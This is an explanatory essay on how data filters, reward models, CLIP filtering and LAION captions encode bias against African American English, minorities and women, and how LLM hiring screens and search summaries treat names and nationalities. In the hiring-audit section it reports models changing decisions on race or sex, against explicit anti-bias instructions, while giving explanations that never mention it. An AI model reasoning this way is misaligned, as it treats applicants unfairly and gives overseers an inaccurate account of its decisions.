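Subject and tone mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. A cheerful profile of a graduating student scored 0.001 out of 1. Accuracy made no significant difference, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as high as those from reliable ones.

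In newer filters, a large language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, usually from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learns to copy those ratings with little enough compute to score a whole crawl. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such filters, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open corpus. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages rose from 2 or lower to at least 3, the usual threshold.

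Rewriting may have made some pages clearer, so part of the increase could be deserved. But the size of the change suggests that style alone can determine whether a page enters the training data. The rewriting test did not cover AAE specifically, but a penalty seems likely because AAE is further from Wikipedia's style than most edited English is.

### How much AAE remains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured the share of AAE in 12 open training corpora. They used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues and counted a document as AAE if AAE was its most probable variety. They scanned eight corpora in full and sampled the four largest. FineWeb-Edu served as a baseline because it deliberately favours educational text.

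| Corpus | Documents classified as AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (baseline) | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

RedPajama-v2 has relatively little filtering and the highest share, although with a margin of error of 0.09 points. The corpora also differ in their sources, so filtering may not explain all of the differences. The two versions of C4 are a cleaner comparison because they come from the same crawl and differ only in the blocklist.

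It is hard to say what the share should be. Many AAE speakers write in standard English online, so their share of the population is not a good guide to how much AAE an unfiltered crawl would contain.

The classifier is also unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts it had selected. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The true share of AAE may therefore be even lower than the figure in the table, unless the classifier also misses a lot of it. The same problem affects the 42% removal rate, since some of the "AAE" pages that the blocklist removed were probably not in AAE.

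The texts that did contain AAE often represented it poorly. The annotators thought 51% of those in C4 were unlikely to have been written by native speakers, and most of these did not look human-written. Some came from companies imitating AAE in ads, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below." At least 12% of the documents classified as AAE shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but they differ from how most people write to a chatbot.

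The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes. They agreed on this question no more often than chance, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave lower average scores to the AAE documents than to the white-aligned ones. This is the most direct evidence that current filters put AAE at a disadvantage, but it has weaknesses. The researchers selected documents with a classifier probability of at least 80%, and few of the C4 texts in that range had turned out to contain AAE. The AAE documents were also shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that short articles receive lower scores. Some of the gap may come from length and subject instead of dialect.

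In another test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday AAE conversation above both song lyrics and tweets. Natural AAE might therefore pass many filters if it were common on the web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### Benefits of filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of a web crawl is repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography or hate speech. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing abusive text makes a model less likely to produce abuse, but also worse at generalizing and at recognizing abuse. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz criticize quality classifiers but accept that these have helped produce better models. Even the C4 blocklist partly worked, because the AAE texts that passed it were less often inappropriate or stereotyped than those in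 the unfiltered version.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are a poor way to weigh these benefits against the loss of dialect. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks draw on material such as academic exams and video captions, which rarely contain AAE. A filter could therefore remove every AAE document without lowering a model's benchmark score.

Adding more AAE text would not by itself solve the problem either. If the additional text consists of lyrics and advertising, a model may learn a caricature, and collecting private conversations without the speakers' consent would create privacy risks. Deas and colleagues recommend involving AAE speakers in choosing sources and checking that representative text survives the filters. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, similarly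 separates recordings that are difficult but valid from those that are wrong, and suggests that native speakers settle doubtful cases. Native speakers could check samples of what a filter removes, since billions of web pages are too many to check in full. Neither paper tests whether its proposal would produce a better model.

### From filtered data to a model's behaviour

The figures so far describe data. Whether filtering changes a model is a separate question, and experiments have answered only part of it.

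For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers trained models on versions of C4 from which they had removed text that a classifier rated as toxic. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. With a strict filter, loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. The filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering out a kind of text therefore makes a model worse at predicting that kind of text. If the classifier wrongly rates AAE as toxic, as earlier research found such classifiers often do, the filtered model should also predict AAE less well.

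*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) directly tested how making existing models less toxic affects their handling of AAE. The researchers used several methods, including further training on non-toxic text. Perplexity, another measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose more for AAE than for white-aligned English, and the models became worse at continuing text written in AAE. The researchers traced this to biased examples in the data used to train toxicity classifiers, and they propose better labelling as one remedy. Because the models were already pretrained, the experiment does not show the effect of applying a blocklist or quality filter to pretraining data.

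These experiments concern how well a model handles AAE. It is much less certain that filtering also causes the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found. A model trained on little AAE may process it poorly without associating its speakers with laziness or crime. Filtering could even reduce such associations by removing texts that mock the dialect. To test this, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without a filter and give both a matched guise test.

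After filtering, a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that AAE needs an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE. For example, "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" takes several. Yang then had nine models process reasoning problems one character at a time, which removes this difference. The accuracy gap between the dialects grew in five models and shrank in four, so how a trained model splits words does not seem to be the main cause of the gap.

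Yang also compared the gradients that documents produce, which are the directions in which training on them would move a model's weights. The AAE and SAE versions of the same problem produced less similar gradients than two unrelated SAE documents did. Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from. This conclusion may be too strong, because pretraining rewards predicting exact words, so two versions with different wording can produce different gradients even if both are easy to learn. The result does suggest that a model may not learn much about AAE from the same content in SAE.

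### How reward models score AAE

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). Developers train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the usual method, the probability that the first of two answers is the better one is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it gives the recorded choices. If the pairs contain little AAE, the model's scores may be less reliable for answers in AAE.

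*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one preferred and one rejected answer. A model was correct when it gave the preferred answer the higher score. Some of the models were language models trained directly on preferences, from which equivalent scores can be calculated. The researchers translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) with ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation.

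All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, with an average of four, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. When a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model scored a refusal higher in SAE but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher in AAE. Such an error could matter for safety, though this example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

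The translations are the main weakness of the experiment. Speakers of AAE rated the spelling rules highly for preserving meaning (4.69 out of 5) but only moderately for naturalness (3.01), so some of the lost accuracy may be due to unnatural text rather than the dialect itself.

Results on human-written AAE make this concern more serious. Mire and colleagues compared the scores that 17 reward models gave to matching AAE and SAE texts. In the machine translations, all 17 models favoured SAE, mostly by a wide margin. In 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets, only six models significantly favoured SAE, while nine favoured AAE. This test also has problems, because the tweets had no prompts and did not resemble a chatbot's answers. Still, it is difficult to claim from this evidence that reward models penalize AAE in general.

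Yang also found mixed results. Reward models scored single tokens found only in African American English (AAE) higher than those found only in Standard American English. When the models scored whole passages of reasoning, the penalty for AAE varied by task and model.

The steering towards SAE was more consistent, at least in the translated data. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored an answer in SAE above the same answer in AAE, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85. Training with these scores would push a language model to answer in SAE whichever dialect the user writes in. This fits the results of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), where SAE continuations were more predictable to six finished models even after text in AAE. But Mire and colleagues did not train language models with their reward models, so how much of this behaviour comes from the reward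 stage can only be inferred.

Whether steering is harmful depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of AAE rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suitable for its role than one that used SAE. A user may reasonably want to write in AAE and get answers in SAE. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because nobody benefits when a reward model scores the worse answer higher.

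### CLIP filtering of images

Image datasets go through a comparable filter. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. Developers use it to discard images whose captions don't seem to describe them, because web captions are often blank, irrelevant or written for search engines. DataComp, a research project on building image datasets, included CLIP filtering in its best-performing baseline.

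Hong, Kohno and colleagues (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024) applied the filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's collection and kept the 30% with the highest similarity. They compared each group's pass rate, the share of its images that survived. As with the C4 blocklist, captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities had low pass rates, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive language. The filter also favours English captions.

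The collection contained no demographic labels, so the researchers used software to estimate the gender and age of people in about 11,000 images with a single face. Images classified as male outnumbered those classified as female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of what was already scarce. Captions that mentioned "technology" or "career" also passed more often when they referred to men, which suggests that CLIP's match scores partly reflect stereotypes.

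The pattern for race was different. Hong and colleagues used CLIP to group faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. Images in the Black group passed the filter most often, followed by the Latino, white and Asian groups. This does not show that CLIP favours Black people, since some groups' images may come from websites with better captions. For the same reason, the researchers do not claim that group membership caused any of the differences. They also did not train image models on the filtered and unfiltered collections, so the effect on generated pictures is still an inference.

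## Names and nationalities as cues that developers already correct

A name is probably the easiest proxy to test, because researchers can change it on a résumé and leave everything else alone. Economists tested human employers this way long before language models screened applications. In a 2004 experiment, they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

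Because the test is well known, developers have had a reason and a way to correct the bias it reveals. Recent audits suggest that they have changed how models respond to names, though not always as one would hope.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024), an early study of language models, examined systems that turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank each résumé by how closely its numbers match those of the job description. These systems favoured white names over Black names, and men's names over women's, more often than the reverse.

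In newer audits, researchers ask chat models to make a decision. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model assessed one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the person should advance to a phone interview.

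The gap depends only on the pairs in which the two candidates received different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. In a similar comparison of men's and women's names across 13 of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women, and two showed no significant gap. The table gives examples, where positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male candidates.

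| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues think changes in training after pretraining explain the reversal. This is plausible, especially since models from eight providers show the same pattern. But the audit included only one model from 2023, and the later models also differ from it in size and pretraining data.

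A model can also have a gap of zero and still be influenced by names. Among the later models, Gemma 4 31B gave different answers within a pair least often, but still did so in 547 pairs (2.3%). Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3,643 pairs (15%). The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, so random sampling should not be responsible. In the four models without a significant racial gap, changing the name still changed some decisions, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. This is better than a consistent preference for one group, but an applicant can still lose an interview because of a name.

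Comparing two names also misses any effect the names share, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. A Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources résumé higher with a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

These gaps are small, but they can affect many people when a screening product is widely used or many employers rely on the same model. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The audit tested general-purpose models, so its results provide little evidence about whether those claims are true.

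### Realistic details bring back the gaps

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most bias from such tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether this holds when the prompt is closer to what an employer might write.

The researchers changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from the information technology sector to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another expressly ruled out both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. The researchers averaged the results over all four.

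In the simple version, the instructions kept gaps below two percentage points in the four open-weight models tested. The researchers then added a company's name, its job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Across the study, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of up to 15.

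Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. An employer who tested only the first prompt could have concluded that explanations solve the problem.

Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Meta's careers page mentions "people from all backgrounds", so Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity was responsible. They deleted all such passages, but gaps of similar size remained. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

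The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cues changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, its explanation for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her government experience was transferable and her 20 years in the field made up for a poorly formatted résumé. Its explanation for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, was his government experience and the outdated format. Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable, and would need to compare the matched pair to see that something was wrong.

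The experiment was simpler than real hiring. The prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, the résumés came from one sector, and the candidates were all Black or white and all men or women. The main lesson is probably how easily a result from one prompt can fail to hold with another, rather than the exact size of the gaps.

### Finding and editing race and sex inside a model

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to change the model's internal processing instead. A language model consists of many layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving a point along one of these directions makes the concept more or less present.

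To find a direction for race, the researchers ran the model on short artificial scenarios, such as hiring or credit decisions, that differed in the race of the person described. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages and σ is the standard deviation of each number in the list, the direction is

u = (m₁ − m₂) / σ, rescaled to length 1.

Dividing by σ keeps numbers that vary widely for other reasons from dominating the direction. The next step is to find the neutral point, which lies halfway between the two groups along this direction:

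b = ½ (m₁·u + m₂·u).

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a point's position along the direction. While the model processes a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

Suppose the average position is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so the neutral point is 2. The edit moves a token at 2.7 back by 0.7 and one at 1.2 forward by 0.8. Both end up at 2, so their positions on this line can no longer lead to different results in later steps. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers applied the edit to every token at every layer, using one direction for race and another for sex.

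Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint is simpler, but in early trials it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers. Zero may be far from any position a model normally uses, while the midpoint lies between two ordinary ones.

In the realistic hiring tests, editing usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from artificial scenarios but also worked on real résumés, so they do not seem to depend on the exact wording of the prompts. The table shows the side effects on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, and on the share of all candidates whom the model accepted in the realistic setting (last column).

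| Model | MMLU, before / after editing | Accepted, before / after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. If two groups of equal size differ by at most 12 points and both move to a rate in between, the overall rate can change by at most six points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would need to check whom it accepts as well as whether it accepts both groups at equal rates.

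The method also requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it to open-weight models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Employers who rent a commercial model would have to ask its developer to make the edit.

### Race implied by a college

Many employers remove names from résumés before anyone reads them, but other details can still reveal a candidate's race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added a line that described the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or majority white (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta.

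With the details from Meta, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also suggest prestige or a field of study, so this preference alone would not prove that the models had inferred race. However, editing the models to remove the race direction, which came from separate scenarios unrelated to these colleges, greatly reduced the preference. At least part of the effect therefore seems to depend on how the models represent race.

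The gap favoured Black candidates, as it did with the names in the same study, whereas Törnberg found that models rated writers of African American English as less hireable. A cue can leave race unstated and still trigger the same response as a name, which complicates the contrast between overt and covert bias. Perhaps models associate Howard with race much as they do "Lakisha", while dialect also affects how educated or professional a text sounds. No study has yet compared all three cues on the same résumés.

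### Alone with an Italian, alone with an Algerian

An incident in August 2026 shows that models can still err against minorities, although the hiring studies might suggest that they now err only in their favor. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout filmed herself typing "I am alone with an Italian" into Google, in French and with "alone" in the feminine form. Google's AI summary recommended that she enjoy the Italian charm, but listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. She then replaced "Italian" with "Algerian". By its second sentence, the new summary was giving the numbers for calling the police or texting emergency services, in case she felt in danger.

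*« Je suis seule avec un Algérien »* (Adil, 2026) reports that when other users tried more variations, the answers changed with nationality, religion, first name and skin colour. The advice was to get away or call the police if the other person was described as African, Arab or Muslim, and to talk about food or tourism if the person was European or North American.

Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, also reproduced a similar response with an English search. Replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not produce it, although other users reported harmful answers for other religions and identities. Mitra, who researches search engines, notes that results can vary with the user's location and the time of the search, and that Google may also sample from several possible answers. Two people who enter the same search could therefore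 accurately report different results.

The French technology site Next repeated the experiment with Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Saliou reports that all three were biased, to varying degrees, towards the Western nationalities tested and against several African ones. All three also presented "gitans", a French term for some Roma people, as dangerous. Saliou attributes this to the prevalence of anti-Roma racism, which attracts less attention than other forms. If Saliou is right, this result is to be expected when developers concentrate on the prejudices people complain about most.

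Google publicly acknowledged the problem. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026) quotes the company as saying that results for this type of search "are not what they should be" and reports that it promised corrections. A few days later, the same searches produced neutral answers that asked for more context. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, which appear without human review, so its details may be unreliable. It dates Google's statement to 20 August, three days before Saliou's date for the comedian's video. Mitra saw a post about the English search, also on 20 August, so Google may have been responding to that post first. The headline of Fraga (2026), *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, also reports a correction.

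The searches named the nationality or religion, so this was overt bias. Only the tests with first names involved a proxy. The harm lies in the difference between the answers about the Algerian and the Italian, since nothing in the user's sentences suggested that either man had done anything wrong. Telling someone who feels unsafe how to reach the police is sensible, and the answer about the Italian also mentioned safety. The model may have treated the mention of an Algerian as a sign that the user was afraid, but that would still reproduce a prejudice by attributing it to the user.

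This evidence is much less systematic than the hiring audits. The reports are mostly of individual searches, with no count of how often each answer appeared. The comedian's result also came from a search summary, which may reflect the web pages Google retrieved as well as what the model learned in training. But several people repeated the result, in two languages and with other chatbots, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

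### Fair answers and stereotyped processing

Even when a model's answers look fair, the processing behind them may follow stereotypes. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test to measure this. In the original test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Most people sort faster when the categories are paired to match a common association, such as men with careers and women with family, than when the pairing is reversed.

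Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens in those steps instead of measuring speed, which is not a useful measure for a language model. In one test, researchers list the words for each category, instruct the model to always sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the other way round, and then ask for the category of a single name, such as "Steve". The instruction determines the correct answer in both versions, so the model can always answer correctly. If it consistently writes more before giving the answer that goes against the stereotype, this suggests that the pairing takes more processing.

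The researchers ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the question. In five of the six tests on race or gender, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B all used significantly more tokens when the instruction contradicted the stereotype. Across all ten tests, o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average for pairings that went against common associations. Its effects were moderate to large in nine tests (Cohen's d from 0.53 to 1.26), while DeepSeek-R1 had smaller effects in eight.

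Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. In all six tests of race and gender, it used more tokens when the instruction agreed with the stereotype. It also refused 21% of all requests, compared with 6% for o3-mini and almost none for DeepSeek-R1. About 84% of Claude's refusals were for pairings that matched a stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's were for pairings that contradicted one. Lee and Lai suspect that safety training caused Claude's results. Training to avoid prejudice would not easily explain why o3-mini refused to pair Black people's names with pleasant words more often than with unpleasant ones.

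Claude's reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials in about 16% of cases, so it sometimes recognized the experiment. But this doesn't explain its unusual token counts, because the mentions were more common with the pairings where it used fewer tokens. The other models hardly ever mentioned the test and still showed the stereotyped pattern.

The measure detects associations, which are not always prejudices. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which is not discrimination. Some of the extra text may come from checking an unusual instruction. The study did not test the models' decisions about people, so it cannot show that models with larger effects treat anyone worse.

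In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found implicit bias in all ten models they tested, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias. The correlation does not prove that the associations caused the choices, but it makes the associations harder to dismiss as harmless.

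### Whether corrections work or only hide the problem

One view is that corrections fix the problems developers target, and the remaining problems are those nobody has worked on yet. Another is that corrections make a model appear fair on familiar tests without removing its biases.

The hiring results mostly support the first view, at least for names. If the later models still had a hidden preference for white candidates, we would expect it to return when the prompt became less familiar, but Karvonen and Marks found a preference in the other direction. The decisions have changed, and a Black applicant faces a different risk when a current model screens by name than when GPT-3.5 did.

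But the models still used race in their decisions, since editing the race direction closed the gap. Developers seem to have changed the effect of race rather than removed it, and sometimes they overcorrected. Employers should be able to choose openly whether to give a small advantage to groups that human employers disadvantage, a policy some people may welcome. These models applied it against explicit instructions and did not mention it in their explanations.

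The second view better explains the evidence outside hiring. The answers about Algerians and Muslims suggest that stereotypes can persist in tasks that developers have not checked, even when the user names the group. The token counts also suggest that associations remain in models whose answers follow instructions perfectly. This could happen because developers trained the models on some situations and the training did not carry over to others. Neither finding shows that developers deliberately hid anything.

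The two views also imply different remedies. If corrections work where they are aimed, developers mainly need to cover more groups and situations, as Google did when it changed its answers. But someone has to find each failure first, and it is unclear how far Google's correction extends beyond the searches people complained about. Editing a model's internal directions carried over better from one hiring prompt to another, and even to colleges, but researchers have not yet tested whether it would have prevented the answer about the Algerian.

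## Web images and their captions: from LAION-400M to Stable Diffusion

If a user asks an image generator for "a photo of an engineer" without specifying sex or race, the generator has to fill in those details. It does so using what it learned from training pictures with the word "engineer" in their captions.

### How captions connect words with faces

Most of these captions are alt text, the short descriptions that web pages include for people who use screen readers. To build the dataset *LAION-400M* (2021), the non-profit LAION searched Common Crawl for images with alt text and downloaded them. It dropped images with fewer than five characters of text, removed duplicates, and used CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and text did not match well enough, which left about 413 million pairs. *LAION-5B* (2022) applied much the same method to billions of pairs, and Stability AI trained the early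 versions of Stable Diffusion, its open image generator, on pictures with English captions from that collection.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. If most training pictures captioned "nurse" show women, the model will usually predict the noise more accurately if it treats "nurse" in a caption as a sign that the picture shows a woman.

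A picture's caption helps determine whether the picture enters the dataset and, if it does, which words the model connects with it. A caption usually describes the whole picture, so the model may associate a word such as "arrest" with the officer and the bystanders as well as the suspect.

Some developers also filter images for beauty. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the program that LAION used to select attractive pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Pictures were more likely to receive a high score if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Among the roughly 625,000 top-rated pictures, 15,706 had "woman" or "women" in the caption and 20 had "lesbian" or "lesbians". The ratings behind the program came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

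### Labelling 200 million people

Researchers often blame a model's bias on its training data, but web datasets lack the demographic labels needed to check this. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added such labels to the 91% of the dataset they could still download in 2022.

An object detector first drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million boxes. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels for such small images did not reliably match human judgement. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

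Three models that can answer questions about images then labelled a sample of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers kept mainly the boxes on which all three models agreed, trained a smaller classifier on them, and ran it on the whole dataset. They did the same for race and ethnicity, using seven categories plus "unclear". For this sample, they chose pictures whose alt text contained a word connected with one of the categories, such as the name of a country.

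Two people checked the results on 648 pictures. The classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the people chose "unclear", for example based on the clothes of someone who was mostly hidden. For race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa (0 if two raters agree no more often than chance, 1 if they always agree) averaged 0.64 between the classifier and a person, and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about this question, here especially about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The labels describe how someone looks to others, which may differ from how that person identifies.

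About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled 28% as White, roughly four times the share it labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear racial or ethnic label. Some parts of the world are also overrepresented in the pictures.

### Crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "inmate". They compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole dataset. If a group accounts for 10% of the dataset and 15% of the pictures with crime words, the change is +50%.

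| Perceived group | Change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These figures do not measure how many people the captions describe as criminals, because the list also includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery", so a picture of a lawyer or even a phone could match. Men commit more crimes, which presumably explains part of the figure for men. News coverage of war and terrorism may explain much of the figure for people perceived as Middle Eastern. The classifier could also have enlarged that figure if it relied on clothing or other cues that are common in news photographs. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these pairs has more opportunity to associate a Middle Eastern appearance with crime.

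The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. People perceived as Middle Eastern had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. In a separate analysis of machine-written descriptions, weapons and the military were among the topics most typical of Middle Eastern men, while management was typical of White men and poverty of Black women.

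### Predicting a model's bias from its data

With these labels, the researchers could test whether imbalances in the dataset predict bias in models. They used words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", taking 2,261 from one list and 356 from another. Each word appears at least 100 times in the dataset. For each one, they took the pictures with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

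They then measured the gender bias of CLIP models that had trained on LAION-400M. For a word c, the formula is

d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over images of women − mean of cos(y, c) over images of men] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all these images.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely CLIP's list of numbers for an image matches its list for the word. Suppose the average similarity with "nurse" is 0.24 for images of women and 0.21 for images of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02. The score is then 1.5, so CLIP associates the word more with women. A negative score would mean a stronger association with men.

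For Stable Diffusion, the researchers measured the share of women in its pictures. They used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" for 3,710 words and aimed to generate 100 pictures per word from each of two versions of the model, or 742,000 in total. They kept only pictures of exactly one person whose gender the labelling model could classify clearly.

Words that appeared more often with women in the dataset also tended to produce more women in the models' output. A linear fit had an R² of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1, 0.63 for version 1.4, and between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test images. The second word list gave weaker results, probably because it contains more general words that often describe things other than people.

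R² measures how much the line improves guesses of the share of women that Stable Diffusion draws for each word. Without any information about the words, the best guess for every word is the overall average. R² is the proportion of the squared error that disappears when the guesses come from the line instead. An R² of 0.64 means that the dataset accounts for 64% of the variation between words in this statistical sense. Girrbach and colleagues use the same sense when they report that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias.

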